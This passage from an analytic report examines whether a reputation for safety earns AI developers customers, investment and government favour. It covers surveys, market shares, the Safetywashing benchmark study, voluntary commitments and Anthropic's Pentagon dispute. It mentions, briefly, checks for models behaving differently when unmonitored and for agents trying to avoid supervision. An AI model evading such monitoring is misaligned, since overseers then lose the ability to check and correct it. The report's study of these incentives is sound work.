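Later polls separate the categories a little better. In Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025), a survey of 876 decision-makers, 52% chose AI expertise as a criterion for picking a supplier, 51% chose data handling and privacy, 45% chose price, and only 17% chose expertise in regulatory compliance. Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* polled just 70 people, who could pick one answer besides cost. Of these, 36% picked performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other systems, and 23% data privacy and security.

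Buyers evidently care about their own data. It is harder to tell whether they care about harm to outsiders, because none of the criteria in Futurum's published results or Gartner's poll concerns it. Managers who wanted a supplier that was working to prevent catastrophes could not select that as a criterion.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. Trust grew in OpenAI as well as Anthropic. When they could, 65% preferred to buy from established software suppliers, partly because they trusted them. Microsoft benefited most. A safety claim can't replace that kind of trust, which comes from years of doing business together.

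VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* argues that businesses pick Claude because it is more predictable than its rivals, rather than because it is smarter. If so, customers do pay for safety in the sense of consistent output. The first person the article cites is an executive who prefers Claude's prose. Buyers can check consistency in a short trial. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* describes business buyers in general as "far less forgiving of claims without proof". Such buyers will favour qualities they can test over those they can't, such as the prevention of catastrophe.

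### What people pay in experiments

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 610 participants could let an AI system personalise their shopping. Personalisation earned them more immediately, but their personal data might leak to a pricing algorithm that would then make them a worse offer. Participants later bid money for a label guaranteeing that no leak would happen in a second round. The bidding method, like the one Burbano used for wages, gave them a reason to bid honestly.

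On average, they bid more than the label's expected monetary value. For example, a label that removes a 30% chance of losing $1 is worth 30 cents to someone who cares only about the expected payoff. So people will pay for safety when they benefit from it themselves and the label is perfectly reliable. Real labels are less reliable. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found gaps between companies' privacy labels and their policies.

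Vagueness about the risk also mattered. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, about half used the AI system, the same as in a comparison group that faced an equal financial risk with no leak. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put significantly more of them off. A developer might therefore win customers by giving a definite probability of harm instead of a vague one, even if the probability isn't low.

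Trust may bring in customers without raising the amount they are willing to pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in various parts of life. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something each month (an odds ratio of 1.52), but among those willing to pay, people with greater trust did not offer significantly more. The study measured trust in AI as a whole, so it can't show how trust in one developer affects sales.

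These participants were all spending for themselves. A test of whether people will pay to protect others could use the bidding method from *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants in which participants chatted with four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. If their bid at least matched the cost of providing the service, they got the subscription at cost. Researchers could offer the same model under two truthful descriptions, one mentioning a precaution that protects the user and the other a precaution that protects the public. The difference between the bids would measure how much more or less people will pay for one precaution than for the other. Business buyers would be harder to study because they decide in committees and spend their employers' money.

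### What the market shares show

Anthropic is the obvious example of a developer with a safety brand and strong sales. The table compares it with its rivals on three measures. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how much businesses spend on connecting their own software to each developer's models. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments data from Ramp, an expense-management company. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's index covers American businesses in its own sample and counts any payment during the month, however small.

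| Developer | Share of business spending on model access, 2025 and 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Large companies using its models in production, January 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | US businesses paying it, October 2026 (Kharazian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40%, then 55% | 44% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 27%, then 31% | 78% | 40.6% |
| Google | 21%, then 9% | – | – |
| SpaceXAI (xAI's business) | – | – | 6.3% |

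The measures differ on who leads, partly because Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies and their survey predates the other figures by months. Sales don't follow reputations for safety very closely on any of the measures. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from businesses. Google lost more than half its share in a year, though its reputation for safety doesn't seem to have fallen comparably.

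SpaceXAI has never made caution its selling point, yet its share of paying businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, twice as much as Anthropic's. Kharazian credits a good coding tool and a popular agent, and thinks SpaceXAI could become "the next Anthropic" the same way. Meta is hard to compare with the others because it gave away its main models for years, and sales figures don't count free use. Menlo Ventures found that open-source models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

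Anthropic's commercial results also follow the quality of its models. It has presented itself as careful since its founding in 2021, but its share of spending jumped much later, when it released models that were unusually good at coding and at working as agents. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) dates Anthropic's first lead over OpenAI in Ramp's data to April 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, which Mowshowitz calls weak by the company's standards. He blames that quarter's poorer models and problems with how one of them, Fable, retained customers' data. Anthropic's reputation for preventing catastrophes presumably did not change that quarter.

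The two surveys by investors both point to capability, despite the investors' opposite interests. Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, concludes that "money follows capability". Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, attribute Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) offers another explanation unrelated to safety, which is that Anthropic focused on business customers early.

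A steady reputation can't explain sudden jumps, but it could still raise sales a little every month, for example by settling the choice between two models that are about equally good. It might matter more to a bank or a hospital than to a software start-up, but businesses like software start-ups account for most of the spending. Kharazian reports that engineering teams made 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses, largely venture-backed ones in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. An engineer can see within hours whether a model's code works. Wang and colleagues also found that 81% of large companies used or tested three or more families of models, so most of them never have to decide which developer they trust most.

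A reputation for safety probably sways most business customers only when competing products are otherwise about equal, though some may require a reputation for protecting customers' data before they will buy. There is little sign that business customers pay extra for efforts to prevent catastrophe.

### When only visible safety pays

If customers reward some kinds of safety work and not others, a developer has a reason to shift effort towards the kinds they reward. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less of what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, because teachers who spend more time on tested material have less time for the rest.

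Suppose a sincere developer has ten safety engineers, each of whom can do one project. Some projects are hidden from customers, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. The best hidden project prevents $10 million of harm, the next best $9 million, and so on down to $1 million for the tenth. Visible projects, such as making a chatbot more polite, each prevent $2 million of harm. The developer values hidden projects at the harm they prevent and visible projects at the reputational return they bring. It gives each engineer the project it values more.

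| Return per visible project | Engineers on hidden work | Engineers on visible work | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 0 | $55 million |
| $2.5 million | 8 | 2 | $56 million |
| $4.5 million | 6 | 4 | $53 million |
| $8.5 million | 2 | 8 | $35 million |

A small reward helps because it moves two engineers from the least useful hidden projects to slightly better visible ones, but larger rewards do damage. At $8.5 million, the developer does four times as much visible safety work as it did at $2.5 million and prevents much less harm. Customers who see only the visible work would think the developer had become safer. An insincere developer, which cares only about the return, would put all ten engineers on visible work at any of these rewards above zero and would look even safer.

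The example assumes that the number of engineers is fixed. If the developer could use its reputational returns to hire more, hidden work need not shrink, and a sincere developer might do more of it than before. That is the best argument for a profitable safety brand. But good safety researchers, computing power and time before a launch are all scarce, so some crowding out seems likely. It would be weaker where one project serves both purposes. For instance, a system that logs an agent's actions for a corporate customer might also catch an agent trying to avoid supervision.

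Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests either weakening the reward for what is easy to measure or finding a better way to measure the rest. Customers can't do much to weaken that reward, since each will still prefer a model that protects their own data.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

The second remedy requires measurements that separate safety from general ability, and many of those available in 2024 did not. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that researchers used to measure safety were measuring general ability instead.

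They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best captures how the models differ. The score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows a selection of the correlations, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

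| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
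| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS was more closely tied to general ability than ability tests typically were to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability and computing power. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

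Ren and colleagues' example from industry is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one half of the test, the text supplies the answer to each question, so a model only needs to read well. The test's makers meant that half as a comparison for the other, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited that half as a safety measure.

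The study's exact figures are out of date because they come from old models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable, since a model that avoids misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But every developer is already trying to make its models more capable in order to sell them, so both sincere and insincere developers can improve their scores on such a benchmark at no extra cost. Better scores therefore can't show which developers are sincere.

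The negative correlations in the table mark problems that grew as models improved. The clearest case is knowledge useful for weapons, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology unless the developer acts to prevent it. Doing so costs money and mostly benefits people who aren't customers. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. A reader of a system card could then ask which safety scores would have risen even if the developer had only made the model bigger.

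### What investors bought

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Axios had suggested in June that this status might lead some investors to discount the shares. Evidently, a formal commitment to safety doesn't prevent a company from raising this much money.

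The price can't show whether investors paid extra for the reputation. They were also buying a business whose revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and nobody knows what that business would have been worth without its safety brand. Some investors may have valued the shares less because of the company's public purpose but bought them anyway for the growth. Before the offering, the research firm PitchBook scored Anthropic on five weighted criteria in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026): capital efficiency, revenue quality, compute independence, governance and the durability of its advantages. A reputation for safety was not one of the criteria, though it could affect several of them.

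Public trading makes a better measurement possible. If Anthropic delays a model for extra testing, researchers can compare how its shares and other technology shares move that day. A fall relative to those other shares would suggest that investors expect the delay to cost more than the goodwill is worth, and a rise would suggest the opposite. This interpretation assumes that the delay itself doesn't reveal a problem investors hadn't known about.

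Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects Anthropic's share price to fall when the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits. Investors will then have reasons to put pressure on the company, he told NPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the first day of trading that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Some of that pressure may come from employees. By NPR's figures, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth about $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the average employee about $440,000.

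## Does a reputation for safety win favour with governments?

Businesses pay mainly for safety that protects them. A government is supposed to protect everyone, so it ought to be the best audience for claims about preventing a catastrophe, and it can offer a developer more than a customer can. If officials believe that a developer is careful, they may regulate it more lightly or later. They may also ask its advice on new rules, which may then favour the developer over its rivals. Governments also buy AI, and some of their contracts are large.

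Officials can take things away too, and in 2026 the American government did this to Anthropic, the developer best known for its caution.

### How self-regulation can forestall a law

Economists have modelled how polluters might win lighter regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a game in three stages. Firms first choose how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. The public then sees these cuts and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result is a legal standard. Finally, firms produce and sell under whatever rules apply.

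Campaigning takes a lot of effort, because people have to find out how the pollution affects them and agree on what to demand. So they will accept somewhat less than a law would give them, as long as the shortfall matters less to them than the effort of campaigning. Firms can exploit this by offering just enough that a campaign isn't worth the effort.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of precaution against AI accidents is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $8 million. If the industry takes no voluntary precautions, a campaign would produce a law requiring 6 units. The industry would pay $48 million for these and $10 million for lobbying, or $58 million in all. Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on the case in which voluntary precautions raise the total that a campaign would achieve, but by less than one for one. Suppose each voluntary unit raises that total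 by 0.2 units.

If the industry volunteers 5 units, the public gets $50 million of benefit without campaigning. A campaign would raise the total to 7 units, worth $70 million, but if it cost $20 million, the public would be no better off. The table shows the same calculation for other campaign costs.

| Cost of a campaign to the public | Voluntary units needed to prevent it | Cost of those units to the industry | What the industry does | Net benefit to the public |
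|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.5 | $60 million | Fights the law, for $58 million | $60 million |
| $4 million | 7 | $56 million | Regulates itself | $70 million |
| $20 million | 5 | $40 million | Regulates itself | $50 million |
| $40 million | 2.5 | $20 million | Regulates itself | $25 million |
| $60 million | 0 | $0 | Nothing | $0 |

The industry regulates itself less when it is harder for the public to campaign. But the public does worse when campaigning is free than when it costs $4 million, because free campaigning leaves the industry with a choice in which fighting is cheaper than regulating itself. In the rows where the industry regulates itself, the public gets more than it would have by campaigning against an industry that had done nothing ($50 million instead of $40 million in the middle row). Maxwell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, self-regulation that prevents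 a law leaves both sides better off than a political fight would.

They also tested whether a greater threat of regulation makes firms cleaner. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no law limited them. Releases relative to industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The analysis allows for the possibility that pollution affects membership, but states with many conservationists may differ in other ways that also make industry cleaner.

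The model's optimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that voluntary measures are binding, for instance because a firm has built them into its factory, and that the public can see them. This assumption fits AI badly, because many safety claims are promises about what a developer will do inside its own offices. If the public believes such a promise, the industry can forestall a law and then save money by not keeping the promise.

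Experiments suggest that even modest voluntary efforts by companies can satisfy people who would otherwise support regulation. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz asked activists, officials and ordinary citizens about strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary efforts by companies and asked again. Malhotra (2019) reports that in the team's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company made a modest effort and 4% when every company made a substantial one. Efforts by only half of the companies made little difference. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has reason to get every company to sign a voluntary commitment, even a weak one.

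Forestalling a law benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to help, so each would prefer to leave the effort to others. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still hold off a law when each one's contribution is decisive, but in fewer circumstances than firms that coordinate. Trade bodies can help firms coordinate. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the American chemical industry's association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Lyon's article in the magazine *Regulation*, describes restoring public trust and heading off excessive government intervention as key aims of the programme.

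### Voluntary commitments in Washington and Brussels

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to guard their models against theft, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

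This was close to Malhotra's broad but modest effort, since most of the leading American developers took part and were already doing some of what they promised. It is much less clear that it forestalled regulation. Three months later, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress passed no general law on AI safety, but it might not have passed one anyway. All the signatories did get a public appearance with Biden, who praised their responsibility, whatever they meant to do afterwards.

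Trump later obtained commitments of his own. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that on September 29, 2026, the White House published an accord on AI safety practices signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories accepted internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that they signed while calls for tighter rules were growing. The theory predicts self-regulation at such times. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

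The accord may lead to a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. In the meantime, a signature doesn't distinguish the six companies from one another. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper by Egorov and Harstad, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delay could benefit a developer even if a law eventually passes, because a model can earn most of its revenue within about a year of release.

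The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act already required them to document their general-purpose models and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that show their compliance in other ways. It also said that, during the first year, it would assume good faith if a signatory hadn't yet carried out every commitment. Under the Act, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and must take commitments under the code into account when it sets them.

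OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. Its partial signature suggests that even a developer without a safety brand can find the safety chapter worth signing for the legal benefits. Meta's refusal is weak evidence of carelessness, because the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

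Still, an insincere developer would find it harder to obtain the European returns than a president's praise, because officials can demand evidence from a signatory and withdraw their leniency if it ignores the code. Signing is therefore closer to what Quek calls a reducible cost, which the sender recovers by keeping its word, though how close depends on how well the Commission checks compliance.

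OpenAI sought this kind of return in the United States too. In August 2025, it urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had voluntarily signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state AI laws that he believed was hurting start-ups.

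The strategy that Sacks described has precedents. Lyon describes how the chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of CFC refrigerants, volunteered in 1988 to stop producing them because they damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and profits were low, but it had a substantial lead in making substitutes. DuPont's promise showed governments that a phase-out was affordable, and they agreed to a complete one in 1990. DuPont gained more from this than any other company. Lyon thinks the benefit to the ozone layer probably outweighed any harm to competition, so a company can profit from a good rule.

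Amodei replied within a week. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed that September, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its most demanding requirements. He also listed points of agreement with the administration, including its plan to speed up data-centre construction.

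The record on individual measures gives each side something:

| Measure | What it would do | Positions of developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024; vetoed) | Make developers of very expensive models take precautions against catastrophe | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Ten-year ban on state AI regulation (Congress, 2025; removed by a Senate vote of 99 to 1) | Stop states from regulating AI | Anthropic opposed it; OpenAI had asked for federal relief from state laws |
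| SB 53 (California, 2025; passed) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for signatories of other frameworks to count as compliant |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (leaked in 2026) | Set federal rules and override a good deal of state law | Anthropic wrote it |

The best evidence for Sacks's argument is that SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. A rule costs a company less if it already complies, as DuPont knew. But OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks too, so the law can't have put them at much of a disadvantage. Start-ups were largely exempt. If complying cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of the revenue of a company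 that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and about 0.14% of Anthropic's $7 billion or so at the time. An advantage over a few growing companies hardly seems worth a quarrel with the White House.

A developer that profits from looking safer than its rivals might prefer weak laws. In a theoretical paper, de Bettignies and Robinson argue that firms sometimes do best by lobbying for inefficient rules and profiting from being "good citizens" under them. If a law forced every developer to be as careful as Anthropic, Anthropic would lose whatever recruits and sales its reputation brings. Its support for regulation is therefore slight evidence against the idea that it cares only about its brand. Its support for SB 53 is weaker evidence, because that law is mostly about disclosure and might make a careful developer easier to recognise.

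The leaked draft bill is more awkward for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that it seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made some mistakes, but said it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when backing SB 53 was "politically perilous to the company".

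The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that opposes state AI laws and started with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. On balance, the capture theory explains the draft bill fairly well and SB 53 poorly. It also doesn't explain why a company seeking favours from officials would keep annoying them.

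### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's reputation did not keep it out of defence work at first. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where it had supported the military since June 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But the Pentagon offered contracts with the same ceiling to OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer, so a reputation for safety was evidently not required.

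The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

On February 27, 2026, Trump announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had never publicly applied to an American company. Hegseth also wrote online that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on.

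The formal letter arrived on March 4 and was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected and that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued a few days later. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the complaint relied on the First Amendment, among other grounds. Because the Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which disagreed.

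In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She saw no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

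On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during a military operation. The court rejected the claim of retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a supplier which is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not a supply-chain risk under that law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By then the government-wide ban no longer applied, but the restrictions on military work remained in force.

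The majority's reasoning matters beyond this case because a limit that reassures one audience can worry another. A general who needs a system to work in an emergency may see a refusal as a malfunction. Safety branding makes this worse by drawing attention to the limits. A developer that had the same limits but publicized them less might have reached a quiet compromise.

OpenAI's response supports that guess. It made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" and relied largely on existing law and its own technical controls to exclude those uses. After public criticism, Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and OpenAI added firmer wording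 on surveillance. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that insisted on enforcing them itself.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Amodei told customers in March that the designation affected few of them, but Anthropic said in court that it had cost the company billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic had a reason to reassure customers and to emphasize its losses in court. Both statements could be true, because a few large contractors can account for a lot of money, and some customers may have left even though the order didn't apply to them.

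The contract was small for Anthropic. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* gives the company's annualised revenue as roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by about the start of June, so the whole $200 million contract was worth 1.4% of a year's revenue at the February rate. Many consumers seem to have liked the company's stand, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Anthropic also first led OpenAI in Ramp's data that April.

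Anthropic's case shows that a government's hostility need not ruin a developer, at least while the government doesn't cut off the developer's supply of chips. A developer with few private customers would have been in much greater danger. The case doesn't show that the dispute was good for business, because Anthropic's coding models were already driving its growth, and its revenue could have more than tripled and still been billions lower than it would have been without the designation.

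The government took a stronger measure on June 12, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. At its annualised revenue rate of $47 billion, Anthropic took in about $2.4 billion every 19 days, although only part of that came from the two models. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* advised investors to check whether the company could restrict access by a user's nationality, since the problem might recur.

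It is hard to say how far Anthropic's reputation contributed to this. OpenAI also limited the release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so officials were not concerned with Anthropic alone. But a developer that publishes hundreds of pages on how dangerous its model could be gives officials a reason to control it. Economists have found a similar risk in other industries. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that a firm that regulates itself strictly reveals that it can do so cheaply, and may become a target for strict enforcement if a law passes. Such a firm may do better to blend in with its industry.

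In its October share filing, Anthropic treats the government as a continuing threat. According to Nolan, the company warns that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also reports that the political risks in the filing include possible nationalisation.

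### What a political stance reveals

A reputation for safety can therefore help or hurt a developer, depending on who governs. In 2023, President Biden praised developers for their promises. In 2026, the Trump administration punished Anthropic, the developer that had most emphasised its caution, and then invited it to sign a safety accord four days after winning the appeal. Treatment can also change under the same president, as Trump's ban came only seven months after the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic.

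This affects what outsiders can infer when a developer supports regulation. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that supporting a bill earns a developer $300 million in goodwill if the next government is friendly to AI regulation and costs it $500 million if the government is hostile. Customers and recruits who admire the stand are worth another $100 million either way. An insincere developer will support the bill if it thinks the chance of a hostile government is below 50%, while a sincere developer that would give up $200 million to see the bill pass will support it if it thinks the chance is below 75%.

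Sincere and insincere developers both support the bill if a hostile government looks unlikely, and both keep quiet if one looks almost certain, so outsiders can't tell them apart in either case. Support identifies the sincere developer only when the chance of a hostile government is between 50% and 75%, and outsiders have to guess how likely the developer thought it was.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's signature on the 2023 commitments is very weak evidence. Its endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 is stronger, because the administration already opposed state regulation of AI. But Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract two months earlier and may not have expected the endorsement to hurt it. Its $20 million gift in February 2026 is stronger evidence still, because it came after Sacks's attack and while the contract was in dispute.

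A political stand that hurts a developer can also have motives unrelated to safety. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of ideological posturing, and a company whose leaders just disliked the administration might have behaved similarly. Anthropic's refusal of military uses is ambiguous in the same way, although it may still be a better test of sincerity than a press release. A developer might also accept losses under one government because it expects a reward from the next. Outsiders could rule out some of these motives by watching whether a developer supports the same rule under governments that like the rule and governments that don't. Export controls allow one such comparison. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has kept supporting them while OpenAI has been giving up its support.

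## Can the returns make safety claims cheaper for an insincere developer?

A reputation for safety can bring a developer recruits, customers and goodwill from some governments. An insincere developer can collect these returns too, so how much outsiders can learn from a safety claim depends on what sincere and insincere developers each give up to make it.

Let *R* be the extra amount an audience pays a developer whose safety claim it believes, compared with one that makes no claim. A sincere developer acts on its claim, which adds *h* to its costs. An insincere developer spends *f* on looking sincere and has a probability *p* of being exposed and losing *L*, so faking costs it *f* + *pL* on average. Each developer makes the claim if *R* exceeds its own cost, *h* or *f* + *pL*.

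Suppose that *h* is $30 million, *f* is $10 million and *L* is $200 million (the figures are invented).

| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Average cost of faking | Return (*R*) | Sincere developer's profit from claiming | Insincere developer's profit from claiming | Who claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $110 million | $100 million | $70 million | −$10 million | Only the sincere |
| 50% | $110 million | $150 million | $120 million | $40 million | Both |
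| 5% | $20 million | $100 million | $70 million | $80 million | Both |
| 5% | $20 million | $25 million | −$5 million | $5 million | Only the insincere |

With a 50% chance of exposure, only the sincere developer makes the claim for a return of $100 million. At $150 million both developers make it, so the claim no longer distinguishes them. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, faking costs $20 million, less than the $30 million that sincerity costs. The claim is then a reversed signal, meaning one that is cheaper or more profitable for insincere developers than for sincere ones.

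The size of the return doesn't cause this reversal, because both developers collect the same *R* and it cancels out of the comparison between their profits. The insincere developer earns more only if *h* exceeds *f* + *pL*, which in this example means a chance of exposure below 10%. A larger return can lead more developers to make the claim, but it can't make faking cheaper than sincerity. It can also hide a reversed signal. At a 5% chance of exposure, only the insincere developer makes the claim if the return is between $20 million and $30 million. At $100 million both make it, so the claim doesn't help distinguish between them.

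An audience that understands this will pay less. Suppose half of all developers are sincere, and the audience pays in proportion to the chance that a developer making the claim is sincere. The chance of exposure is again 50%, so faking costs $110 million.

| Payment if the audience were certain | Insincere developers that claim | Chance that a claimant is sincere | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|---|
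| $100 million | 0% | 100% | $100 million |
| $150 million | 36% | 73% | $110 million |
| $200 million | 82% | 55% | $110 million |
| $300 million | 100% | 50% | $150 million |

In the $150 million row, the audience would pay only $75 million if every insincere developer made the claim, and faking would lose money. If none of them did, the audience would pay the full $150 million and faking would be profitable. Faking breaks even when 36% of them make the claim. As the reward grows, more of them make the claim, and it gradually becomes less informative until the audience learns nothing new from it.

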